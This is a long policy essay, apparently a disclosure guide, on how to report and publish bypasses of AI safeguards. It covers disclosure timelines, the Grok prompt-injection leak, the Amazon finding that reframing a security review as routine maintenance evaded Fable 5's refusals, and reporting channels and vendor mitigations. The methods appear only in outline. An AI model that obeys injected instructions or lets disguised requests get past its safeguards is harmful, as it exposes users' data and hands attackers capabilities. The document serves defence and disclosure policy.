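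The second rung is the most useful for buyers, provided the finder also gives the success rate for unaltered inputs and the date of the test. 0DIN, a Mozilla-founded network that collects jailbreaks, publishes scores for each model it tests. CyberSecTools' *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak* describes an entry in which GPT-4o scores 65.41 on one date and 91 on another. A reader who saw only one of those scores could badly misjudge the model. 0DIN reserves the full prompts and detection signatures for subscribers, but the public entry also explains the tactic, so it reaches the third rung.

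An outline of a bypass now helps attackers more than it used to. According to *Policy Pulse*, the security firm Trail of Bits asked a preview model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the software running inside it. In one of its three escapes, the model wrote its own exploit for a recently disclosed bug that had no public one. That bug was a flaw in code, but an attacker could presumably also have a model try variations on an outlined bypass until one worked. Withholding the working material still stops the least capable attackers, but it probably delays the others for less time than it did a few years ago.

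### Whether to publish a proof of concept

In 2022, CSET called for disclosures to include more working exploits, or proofs of concept, arguing that they posed little risk and that users need them for testing. Defenders can often tell whether ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, for example by checking the version number, but this is harder with a model that has adapted to one customer.

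Customers with adaptive models still need to run their own tests. This is less necessary when one hosted model serves everyone, since most customers can learn what they need to know from the finder's measurements.

The claim of low risk no longer holds for the strongest language models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks* reports that Astra, launched in September 2026, was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's own framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits without a person directing each step. A working universal jailbreak could give these capabilities to anyone who copied it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that some former members said they were willing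 to use chemical or biological weapons.

A universal bypass is also hard to demonstrate safely. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often write a demonstration that only opens the calculator, so an attacker still has work to do. A finder can demonstrate an email-filter bypass with a link to a blank page, but a criminal only has to replace the link. A jailbreak shown on a mildly forbidden question has the same problem if it also works on serious ones. A sample that gets one file past one product is much safer to publish, and the vendor can block it, but it is less useful to defenders than a test of the universal technique.

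Finders can avoid some of this by letting people test without publishing the material. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Claude models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the last figure is a minimum because 0DIN lost access partway through. Buyers can compare the models without seeing the prompts, but they have to trust 0DIN's counts, and 0DIN uses the results to promote its own scanner. A second tester with access to the same catalogue could check the counts.

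CSET's advice therefore still makes sense for the vendor, who should always get the working material, and for testers the finder can identify and trust. Public release is reasonable for narrow bypasses with limited consequences. If a jailbreak unlocks serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, the finder should keep the prompts private even after a fix, because they may still work on other developers' models or on open-weight copies.

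### Setting a date when no complete fix exists

A fixed date, such as the 90-day deadline, is simple, and the vendor can't postpone it by arguing about whether the problem is solved. But customers may still be exposed when the date arrives, and a finder who has promised full details will publish them anyway.

Hardware researchers sometimes accept that outcome. In June 2026, the security firm Paradigm Shift released working code for a flaw in the startup software of iPhones from the XS to the 11. iClarified's *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (2026) calls the flaw unpatchable, because Apple builds that software permanently into the chip. Waiting longer would not have produced a repair. Paradigm Shift had told Apple beforehand and coordinated the publication with it, according to Letem světem Applem's *Bezpečnostní noční můra pro Apple* (2026).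 However, the iPhone case is a poor precedent for publishing AI jailbreak prompts, because the iPhone attack requires a USB connection to the phone, while using a jailbreak prompt requires only an account.

The finder can instead wait until the vendor has a mitigation that passes a test. This protects customers better when the vendor is working in good faith, but a slow vendor can delay publication forever. The test may also be too easy. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes a published exploit for the programming language Ruby that chained together several pieces of existing code. Ruby's maintainers changed enough of the pieces to break that chain, and the researcher Luke Jahnke built a new one from the rest. A vendor who trains a filter on the finder's samples can make the same mistake.

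A vendor could also pass the test by lowering its blocking threshold, then raising it again after complaints about lost mail. A fair test therefore uses new variations and checks for false alarms.

Withholding the details indefinitely avoids giving attackers a method, but it doesn't stop them from finding the same method themselves. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, published a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that closely resembled one that another researcher had developed independently slightly earlier. If both had stayed silent, users would not have learned about the jailbreak, and any criminal with the same idea would have had more time to use it. Permanent secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the finder's claims or the vendor's reply.

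These options work better in combination. The finder can announce the bypass, its class and its success rate on a fixed date, since customers need that information most if the vendor has done nothing. The outline can wait until a mitigation has been tested, or until a final date if the vendor stalls. Working material can stay private until a review finds that it no longer endangers anyone. For weapons-related jailbreaks, the outline should have no automatic release date either.

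### Grok, Pliny and academic papers

In the case of the Grok leak, the vendor neither fixed the problem nor discussed a date. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in a web page could make the chatbot send a user's data to an attacker. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, lists names, locations and chat histories among the exposed data.

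Adversa AI, a security firm, reported the attack on Grok to xAI and its bounty programme on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable, and it didn't answer messages on 4 and 10 August. The firm reproduced the attack on 19 August and published the next day, 78 days after its first report. Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) went online.

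The delay seems fair because it was well beyond CERT/CC's 45 days and xAI had a poor record with such reports. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes an earlier researcher who answered xAI's questions about similar leaks for weeks before the company closed every report as "Informational". Publication also gave users a reason to stop asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar pages.

xAI had some excuse for not finding a complete cure. Ars Technica argues that language models can't solve the root causes of prompt injection. But a company can still close a particular leak, and Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti* notes that Microsoft had released a patch for a bug in its Copilot assistant. In July, the company behind Grok had itself reacted quickly to publicity about a different problem. A researcher reported that its coding tool was uploading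 far more of customers' code than it needed, and Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) says the uploads appeared to stop shortly afterwards. That was probably a much easier change to make.

The amount of detail is more debatable. Adversa AI withheld the working material but explained the attack step by step, including the standard tools involved, so a capable programmer could probably rebuild it. The firm wanted defenders to be able to detect attempts. But most of its advice is about limiting what an AI agent can do after reading untrusted content, and defenders could have followed that advice with a much vaguer description. Adversa AI also had a commercial reason to publish a striking technical account, because it sells a product that it says stops the attack on coding agents.

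The technique in the same post also got Gemini to produce content it normally refuses, but Adversa AI published without notifying Google because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply by August, though not to zero, for unknown reasons. The exclusion explains why Adversa AI expected little from a report, but the firm could still have sent one before publishing a detailed outline.

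Pliny used to publish working jailbreaks immediately. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, he posted a jailbreak within a day, although OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 contest for people who reported new risks. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), posting publicly probably hurt his chances of a prize. Notifying OpenAI first would have achieved less than usual because the models were open-weight.

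The consequences were larger in June 2026. 0DIN attributes the Fable 5 shutdown to a viral jailbreak that Pliny had posted days earlier. This may not be the narrow jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention. If 0DIN is right, one public jailbreak led to a shutdown when the 11 in 0DIN's own catalogue had not.

In July, Pliny said he was withholding a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period. He changed both the timing and the content of his disclosure, publishing only that the jailbreak existed. Outsiders can't judge such an announcement without knowing which developers have the details and when the period ends. A finder can safely publish both facts, and a public end date gives the developers a reason to hurry.

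Academic authors have more formal obligations. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a study of 80 papers on attacks against language technology, notes that authors at major conferences and journals must follow the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing. Under the code, they should avoid harm, but it doesn't set a delay or a level of detail. Peer review often delays publication anyway, so an author who notifies the vendor when submitting a paper may give it months of warning, unless the author posts a preprint first.

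*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) is an example of careful disclosure. Its researchers worked with maintainers on mitigations, waited until an agreed time to release details that would enable an exploit, and privately sent the whole paper to every affected vendor. Their task was easier than that of someone disclosing a jailbreak, because engineers could repair the software flaws they had found.

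Nobody seems to have measured how often authors meet these obligations. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 security papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others may have had nothing to disclose, so this isn't a compliance rate. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking. One reported coordinated disclosure, and the reviewers judged that the question didn't apply to the other 53.

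The same review found that 68% of the papers had an ethics statement, but 43% didn't say whether the hacking tool was available to others, and only 31% mentioned countermeasures. An author can therefore satisfy a reviewer's questions about ethics without saying whether they released the tool, which is the choice that most affects attackers.

### A release plan for an invented email filter

Suppose a researcher finds a simple change that gets 420 of 500 phishing messages (84%) past an email filter. Only 15 of the same messages (3%) get through unaltered. All the links lead to blank pages, and the filter runs on the vendor's servers. The researcher could send the vendor this schedule with the first report:

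| Date | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Vendor | Full method, test messages, both success rates and all the dates below |
| 25 February (day 45) | Public | Product name, class of weakness, both rates, date of the test, the vendor's reply and any settings that help |
| 12 April (day 91) | Public | Method in outline, if the vendor's mitigation has passed a retest |
| 12 July (day 182) | Public | Method in outline, even if the mitigation has failed |
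| 10 January 2028 | Researcher and vendor | Review of whether anyone still needs to keep the working material private |

The February notice goes out whether or not the vendor has responded. If the vendor never produces a mitigation, customers still have four and a half months to add other protections before the outline appears. Publishing the outline without a mitigation is a reasonable compromise for phishing, but it would give attackers too much if the bypass helped them with weapons.

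For the retest, the researcher writes 200 new variations and sends them through the updated filter. The filter misses 3% of ordinary phishing, so a fair test would allow some misses, perhaps up to 12. If the variations' results are independent, a filter that misses 3% would pass about 99% of the time, while one that still misses 10% would pass only about 3% of the time. Variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so the researcher should make them as different as possible. The vendor should also run a batch of legitimate mail through the filter to show that false alarms haven't risen.

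If the vendor needs another fortnight to finish a mitigation it can already demonstrate, the researcher can delay the outline but not the February notice. If criminals start using the bypass, the researcher should issue the notice that day with enough detail for customers to recognise the messages, even if this reveals part of the method.

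## Telling coordinators, other vendors or a government

A researcher who gets phishing messages past one email filter may need to tell only that filter's vendor before publishing. Other findings affect people the vendor has no reason to contact. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that AI failures may transfer between models and that several parties can help reduce them. A company that built an assistant on the affected model can't retrain the model, but it can stop the assistant from opening files until the developer has a remedy. If the bypass helps people attack banks or hospitals, officials may have to warn those institutions.

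*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If a finder tells only one developer and publishes 90 days later, the others may learn of the bypass on the same day as attackers.

Telling more people also makes a leak more likely, and some recipients have powers that the finder may not want them to use. In June 2026, a report about Anthropic's Fable 5 reached the US government, and a day later the model was offline worldwide.

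### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme through which developers of the most capable models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, the section on this scheme did not authorise any compulsory licensing.

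Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, before the scheme existed. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government hadn't objected. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, but it made an exception for Fable 5, relying on safety classifiers.

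Amazon researchers found a way around those classifiers within days. Katie Moussouris, who read their paper, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but did much the same work when they presented the task as routine maintenance. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

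On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

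On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval. US rules treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

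Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's own timeline mentions only Amazon's report, not the Pliny jailbreak that 0DIN blamed for the shutdown.

### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

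Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Three days later, Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that the situation escalated when Jassy spoke to officials. They had interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides, but they don't say when Amazon notified Anthropic or who told them that it had.

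Other evidence partly supports them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. But Anthropic had already reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so someone other than the government had presumably supplied it. Moussouris writes that Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and that nobody expected an export order. Anthropic therefore almost certainly had the report before the order, but this evidence doesn't show that it had the report before Jassy's calls the previous day.

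Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told officials, but with very little notice. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to officials, so Anthropic can't have had much longer than that to respond.

Amazon may not have chosen that timing freely. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon could hardly have waited out a normal embargo before replying. Amazon hasn't confirmed this, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It also had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate, because it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire.

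### The dispute over severity

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, but they didn't publish a technical case. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same bypass. Evidence of such use would have justified much more haste than Amazon's demonstration did. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

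Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. The company also tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight reproduced it.

These tests show that Amazon's results didn't require a model as strong as Fable 5, but they don't show the most the technique could have achieved. If weaker models can also find the flaws in a test, the test can't show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only it can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Trying it on much harder code would have given better evidence.

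Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders need to ask a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it, and she thought the researchers' requests worked because they were defensive. Anthropic had asked for her opinion and her firm sells vulnerability management, so she was not disinterested. But she has decades of experience with disclosure and sat on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

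Kahn identifies the weakness in her argument, which is that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws and get the same answer. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's concern centred on the proof of concept, which security teams also use to understand a flaw.

It still seems right to call the finding a bypass, because Fable 5 refused the direct request and Anthropic acknowledged that the technique gave access to behaviour that its safeguards normally block. However, Anthropic also blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it described this as a borderline case within that margin. A bypass that only gives access to such requests isn't very serious.

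The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic updated them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its summary gives no figures, and safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap. Even so, it is awkward for the department that its own experts apparently approved of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

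Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. We can't tell much from that figure about how well it blocks variations on the technique. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders do this kind of work every day. She had earlier written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about this particular technique, but the extra false alarms do weaken the model for defenders, as she predicted.

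The 99% figure makes the benefit look clearer than it is. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment would therefore probably lose very little. But a programmer whose request is blocked by mistake gets a weaker model for work that may need the stronger one.

### When officials hear before anyone agrees on severity

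The government imposed the controls about a day after Jassy's first call and took 18 days to lift them. Part of the difficulty was that the Commerce Department could only restrict who received the models, whereas Anthropic could retrain a single classifier. The department's order also cut off access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. A way around Fable 5's classifiers made no difference to those organisations, but they lost a tool they were using to find and fix flaws.

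Officials had some reason to hurry. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class were dangerous, and one of its largest investors was now telling officials that the safeguards had failed. They couldn't quickly check how serious the failure was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

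Amazon's report was not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. A government that trusted the vendor might have reacted more calmly to the same report, so the case is weak evidence of how officials usually respond.

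An agreed severity scale might have helped, but probably not by itself. Any rating would have depended largely on the comparison with weaker models, and Anthropic had already told officials that other models could do the same things, without persuading them. The officials needed a test by somebody they trusted. CAISI could have run the comparison, and even a rushed test over a weekend would have given both sides results to discuss before the order.

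A finder who goes to a government can reduce this risk by sending a written report to a technical agency or a coordinator, rather than mentioning the finding to a minister on a call. The report should include the results of the same test on weaker models, the vendor's reply, and what the finder wants officials to do. If nobody has confirmed the severity, the finder should state that near the top. The finder shouldn't wait for agreement on a severity score when criminals are already using a bypass against hospitals and the vendor won't act, but Amazon's finding, as published, was far less urgent than that.

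Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Finders may also become more cautious if reporting one narrow bypass can lead to the removal of a product that they and their customers depend on.

### CERT/CC and CISA

CERT/CC is the most established route for a bypass that affects several vendors. For the two jailbreaks it published in 2025, it contacted seven companies itself. It accepts reports about any vendor's products, and people can submit them anonymously.

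Finders now have to choose between CERT/CC and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Both had handled cases through VINCE, a platform Carnegie Mellon runs. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open its own successor, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, and that all reports to CISA must go there after 17 November. People can still contact CERT/CC and use the older portal.

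CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a "security control". This definition helps someone reporting a bypass, because a malware classifier is surely a security control. It covers bypasses more clearly than the CVE programme's rules do. But the authority that CISA cites concerns critical infrastructure, which describes a hospital's mail filter better than a chatbot that students use for homework.

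CERT/CC's main weakness is that it can't force a vendor to act. It can set a publication date and name the companies that didn't respond, but that may not worry a company that considers jailbreaks out of scope. Many AI researchers also don't know that these coordinators exist. Longpre and colleagues found that they were much less aware of CERT/CC and CISA than software security specialists were.

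### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool they described in June 2026, so that a finder can write one report and send it to everyone who needs it. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers, who tried out prototypes by reporting real flaws that they had found earlier. The systems turned out to ask for very different amounts of information:

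| Reporting form | Products covered | Required questions | Total questions | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Someone whose jailbreak works on three companies' models would have to fill in three of these forms, and none of them would notify a coordinator. They also couldn't easily reuse their answers, because the forms use different categories for flaws and harms.

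FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool stops and directs the finder to the right authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. A finder with a new jailbreak and no known victims would answer "no" and then "yes", and would then get questions about malicious use.

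As the finder names the affected products, the tool shows the vendors' relevant policies and suggests recipients. Developers had told the researchers that they can't reproduce a problem from a model's name alone. They also need the version, the location and how the person accessed the model, since someone might use Claude through Anthropic's website or inside another company's code editor.

The finished report is a file in JSON-LD, a standard format that labels each piece of information so that the recipient's software can sort it. The finder can download the file and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The finder can also choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, and FLARE-AI delivers the report through their software interfaces or official email addresses. If the report names a model, the tool automatically adds the developer,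 security teams, coordinators and incident databases to its suggested recipients.

That automatic list suits harm that has already happened better than a bypass that still works. Incident databases mostly exist to inform the public, so a finder with a working jailbreak should remove them from the list. Recipients also have different rules about what they may publish. The finder should state one publication date in the report and leave out the working material until each recipient has provided a secure way to receive it.

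Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. They acknowledge that people could abuse the delivery system, and that small developers may struggle to adapt their systems to the format. Several organisations helped design FLARE-AI and promised to connect to it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and depends on developers' willingness to engage. It was also designed around AI developers, so someone who bypasses an antivirus product may find that its vendor isn't on the list and have to email the file.

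### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks and defences. This should be faster than waiting for an outsider to write to each company. A developer that receives a new jailbreak can warn the others the same day and send them examples for training their own classifiers.

It is hard to tell how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish that information. Longpre and colleagues found that reports rarely seem to reach competitors, which suggests members may share little. A developer may hesitate to give a competitor proof that its safeguards failed, particularly just before a product launch. Companies outside the Forum don't benefit unless a member chooses to tell them.

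A finder therefore shouldn't assume that one member will pass a report on to the rest. The finder can reasonably ask the first developer whether it will share the report, with whom and by when, and contact the others directly if the answer is vague. Anyone who has signed a bounty's non-disclosure agreement should first check whether it allows them to contact other developers.

### The government clearinghouse

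The executive order of 2 June also required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, together with other agencies and any companies that wanted to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and decide which patches to distribute first. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries.

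Whether it will accept bypasses is uncertain. In June, Axios expected it to handle reports about jailbreaks and prompt injection. But the order mentions only software vulnerabilities and patches, so a report about a model's mistakes may not qualify.

In August, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a tool that takes in the growing number of reports produced with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Under the broad statutory definition, a jailbreak report might become a case, but someone screening thousands of reports for patchable bugs could easily discard it. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts considered the government's promises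 overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The terms are also unclear. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the launch announcement left open, including how long findings would stay among the participants and whether a participating software company could warn customers outside the programme. A finder who hands over a report may therefore be agreeing to an embargo with no end date.

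A bank could also expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities, according to a cybersecurity lawyer cited in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* reports that Congress had authorised the core legal protections for sharing such information only until 30 September 2026, so a company would need to check whether they are still in force before sending anything.

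Some reports will reach officials even if the finder doesn't want them to. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can expect the company to tell officials too, and may want to ask what it plans to send them.

### A proposed independent body

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports against a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. Outside specialists would judge whether, for example, a model's answer about a pathogen was dangerous. The organisation would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited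 embargo. It would also help the developers share defences, for instance by hosting examples for them to train classifiers on.

Once the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The organisation would publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each model's developer took to respond. These figures would be valuable because only the developers can currently compile them, and they have little reason to publish unfavourable ones.

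This plan would have improved the handling of Fable 5 if the grading had come before the notification. Officials would then have received a severity rating, and the evidence for it, from someone other than Anthropic. The organisation would need access to several companies' models and enough specialists on call to grade a report within days. If grading took a month, people would go back to contacting ministers directly.

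The outside organisation would find it difficult to stay independent, since developers would fund the bounties and help write the standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose appeals to an independent expert when a developer grades reports about its own products. An outside organisation would need a similar process for finders who think it has been too lenient with a developer. Identity checks would also exclude some of the best-known jailbreakers, who work under pseudonyms. CERT/CC has an advantage here because it accepts anonymous reports.

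The most serious risk is a leak, because an organisation that collected working jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for criminals and intelligence agencies. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about any central store of unfixed flaws, and it is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no copies. The organisation could delete prompts after a set period, but then it couldn't retest them on new models, which is one of the more useful things it might do.

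No such organisation exists yet. For now, someone whose jailbreak works on several hosted models can ask CERT/CC to coordinate a single publication date, and can then send each developer a short notice with the case number.

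## What a vendor should do when a bypass is already public

A vendor that first learns of a bypass from a blog post has to investigate, fix and explain the problem at the same time, while attackers read the same post. The vendor can argue later about whether the finder should have contacted it first. Customers need to know within a day or so whether the claim is true and what they can do until the problem is fixed.

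### Finding out what fails

The vendor should start by reproducing the bypass. If the post leaves out the working details, the vendor should ask the finder for them the same day. It should also ask whether the finder plans to publish more, since Skylight released its withheld material seven weeks after its first post. Engineers should test the product as customers run it, with the default settings and the most common changes to them. A vendor that tests only the strictest configuration may decide the claim is false even though most of its customers are exposed.

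The vendor's next step is to measure the bypass's success rate on its own data, because the finder's sample may be unusual. Suppose engineers take 2,000 recent malicious files, of which the product normally catches 1,960 (98%). After they apply the technique, the model alone catches 700 (35%), and the whole product, including its rules and behaviour monitoring, catches 1,300 (65%). The model has failed badly, but customers are less exposed than they would be if they relied on it alone. Cylance's argument with Skylight over the word "universal" might have ended sooner if Cylance had published a breakdown like this.

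Engineers should also search stored files and logs, including those from before publication, for signs of the technique. The search shows whether attackers are using the bypass, which affects how much disruption the vendor should accept from a stopgap. In the EU, finding such attacks may also start a legal deadline.

The vendor then has to find every affected product. The same model may run in a home edition, in old versions that customers never updated, and in products from other companies that license the engine. According to Skylight, Cylance's home edition remained vulnerable after the business edition was fixed. For a hosted language model, the products to check include older models still on sale and other companies' applications built on them. Engineers should test each one, because two products with similar names may use different versions of the model.

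### Stopgaps and repairs

| Measure | What it stops | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block the published technique | Copies of the published attack | Variations may get through |
| Check inputs for tampering | Inputs altered in a recognisable way | Some legitimate inputs look altered too |
| Remove easily manipulated features | Attacks that depend on those features | The model loses information, and attackers can try the remaining features |
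| Retrain on altered examples | Variations similar to the training examples | It takes longer and can cause new mistakes |
| Add a layer that doesn't use the model | Attacks that the extra layer recognises | Somebody has to maintain it, and it has gaps of its own |

Blocking the published technique is usually the quickest stopgap, and a vendor can often do it within hours. It helps because many attackers will copy what they read, but it doesn't correct the model's mistake. If a model treats a whole category of content as too strong a sign of safety, attackers can still use the rest of that category after the vendor blocks one example.

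Attackers can also use the post as a starting point for new variations. Suppose that after the vendor blocks the published bypass, each new variation has only a 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 60 independent variations has about a 95% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the product runs on the customer's computer, he can try them all on his own copy without the vendor noticing.

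*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats this problem theoretically. It considers a guardrail that decides whether an AI agent may run a given program. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. Under the paper's definition of danger, there are infinitely many dangerous programs, so any finite blacklist misses some. The paper also proves that no algorithm can be both sound and complete. A guardrail can still have either property alone. For example, one that blocks every program is sound.

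Checks for tampering cover more cases than a blacklist because they detect signs that someone has manipulated an input, whatever material they used. They work best when legitimate files rarely show those signs. Removing the features that attackers can manipulate addresses the cause more directly, but those features were presumably in the model because they helped it tell good files from bad, so without them it may start flagging legitimate programs.

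Engineers can retrain the model to classify altered inputs correctly by generating many variations of the bypass, labeling them and adding them to the training data. The model then tends to handle similar variations better, but not necessarily other kinds of manipulation. Engineers also have to check that it still catches older threats and doesn't flag too many ordinary files. For example, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique but raised more false alarms during routine coding.

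A layer that doesn't depend on the model gives some protection even if retraining works less well than hoped. For malware, this could be a signature, a hand-written rule or a limit on what unfamiliar programs may do. For an assistant that reads email, it could be requiring the user to approve each message before the assistant sends it. If half the attacks get past the model and the extra layer stops 60% of those, 20% of all attacks succeed. The real figure may be higher, because an attacker who knows about both layers will look for a method that defeats both.

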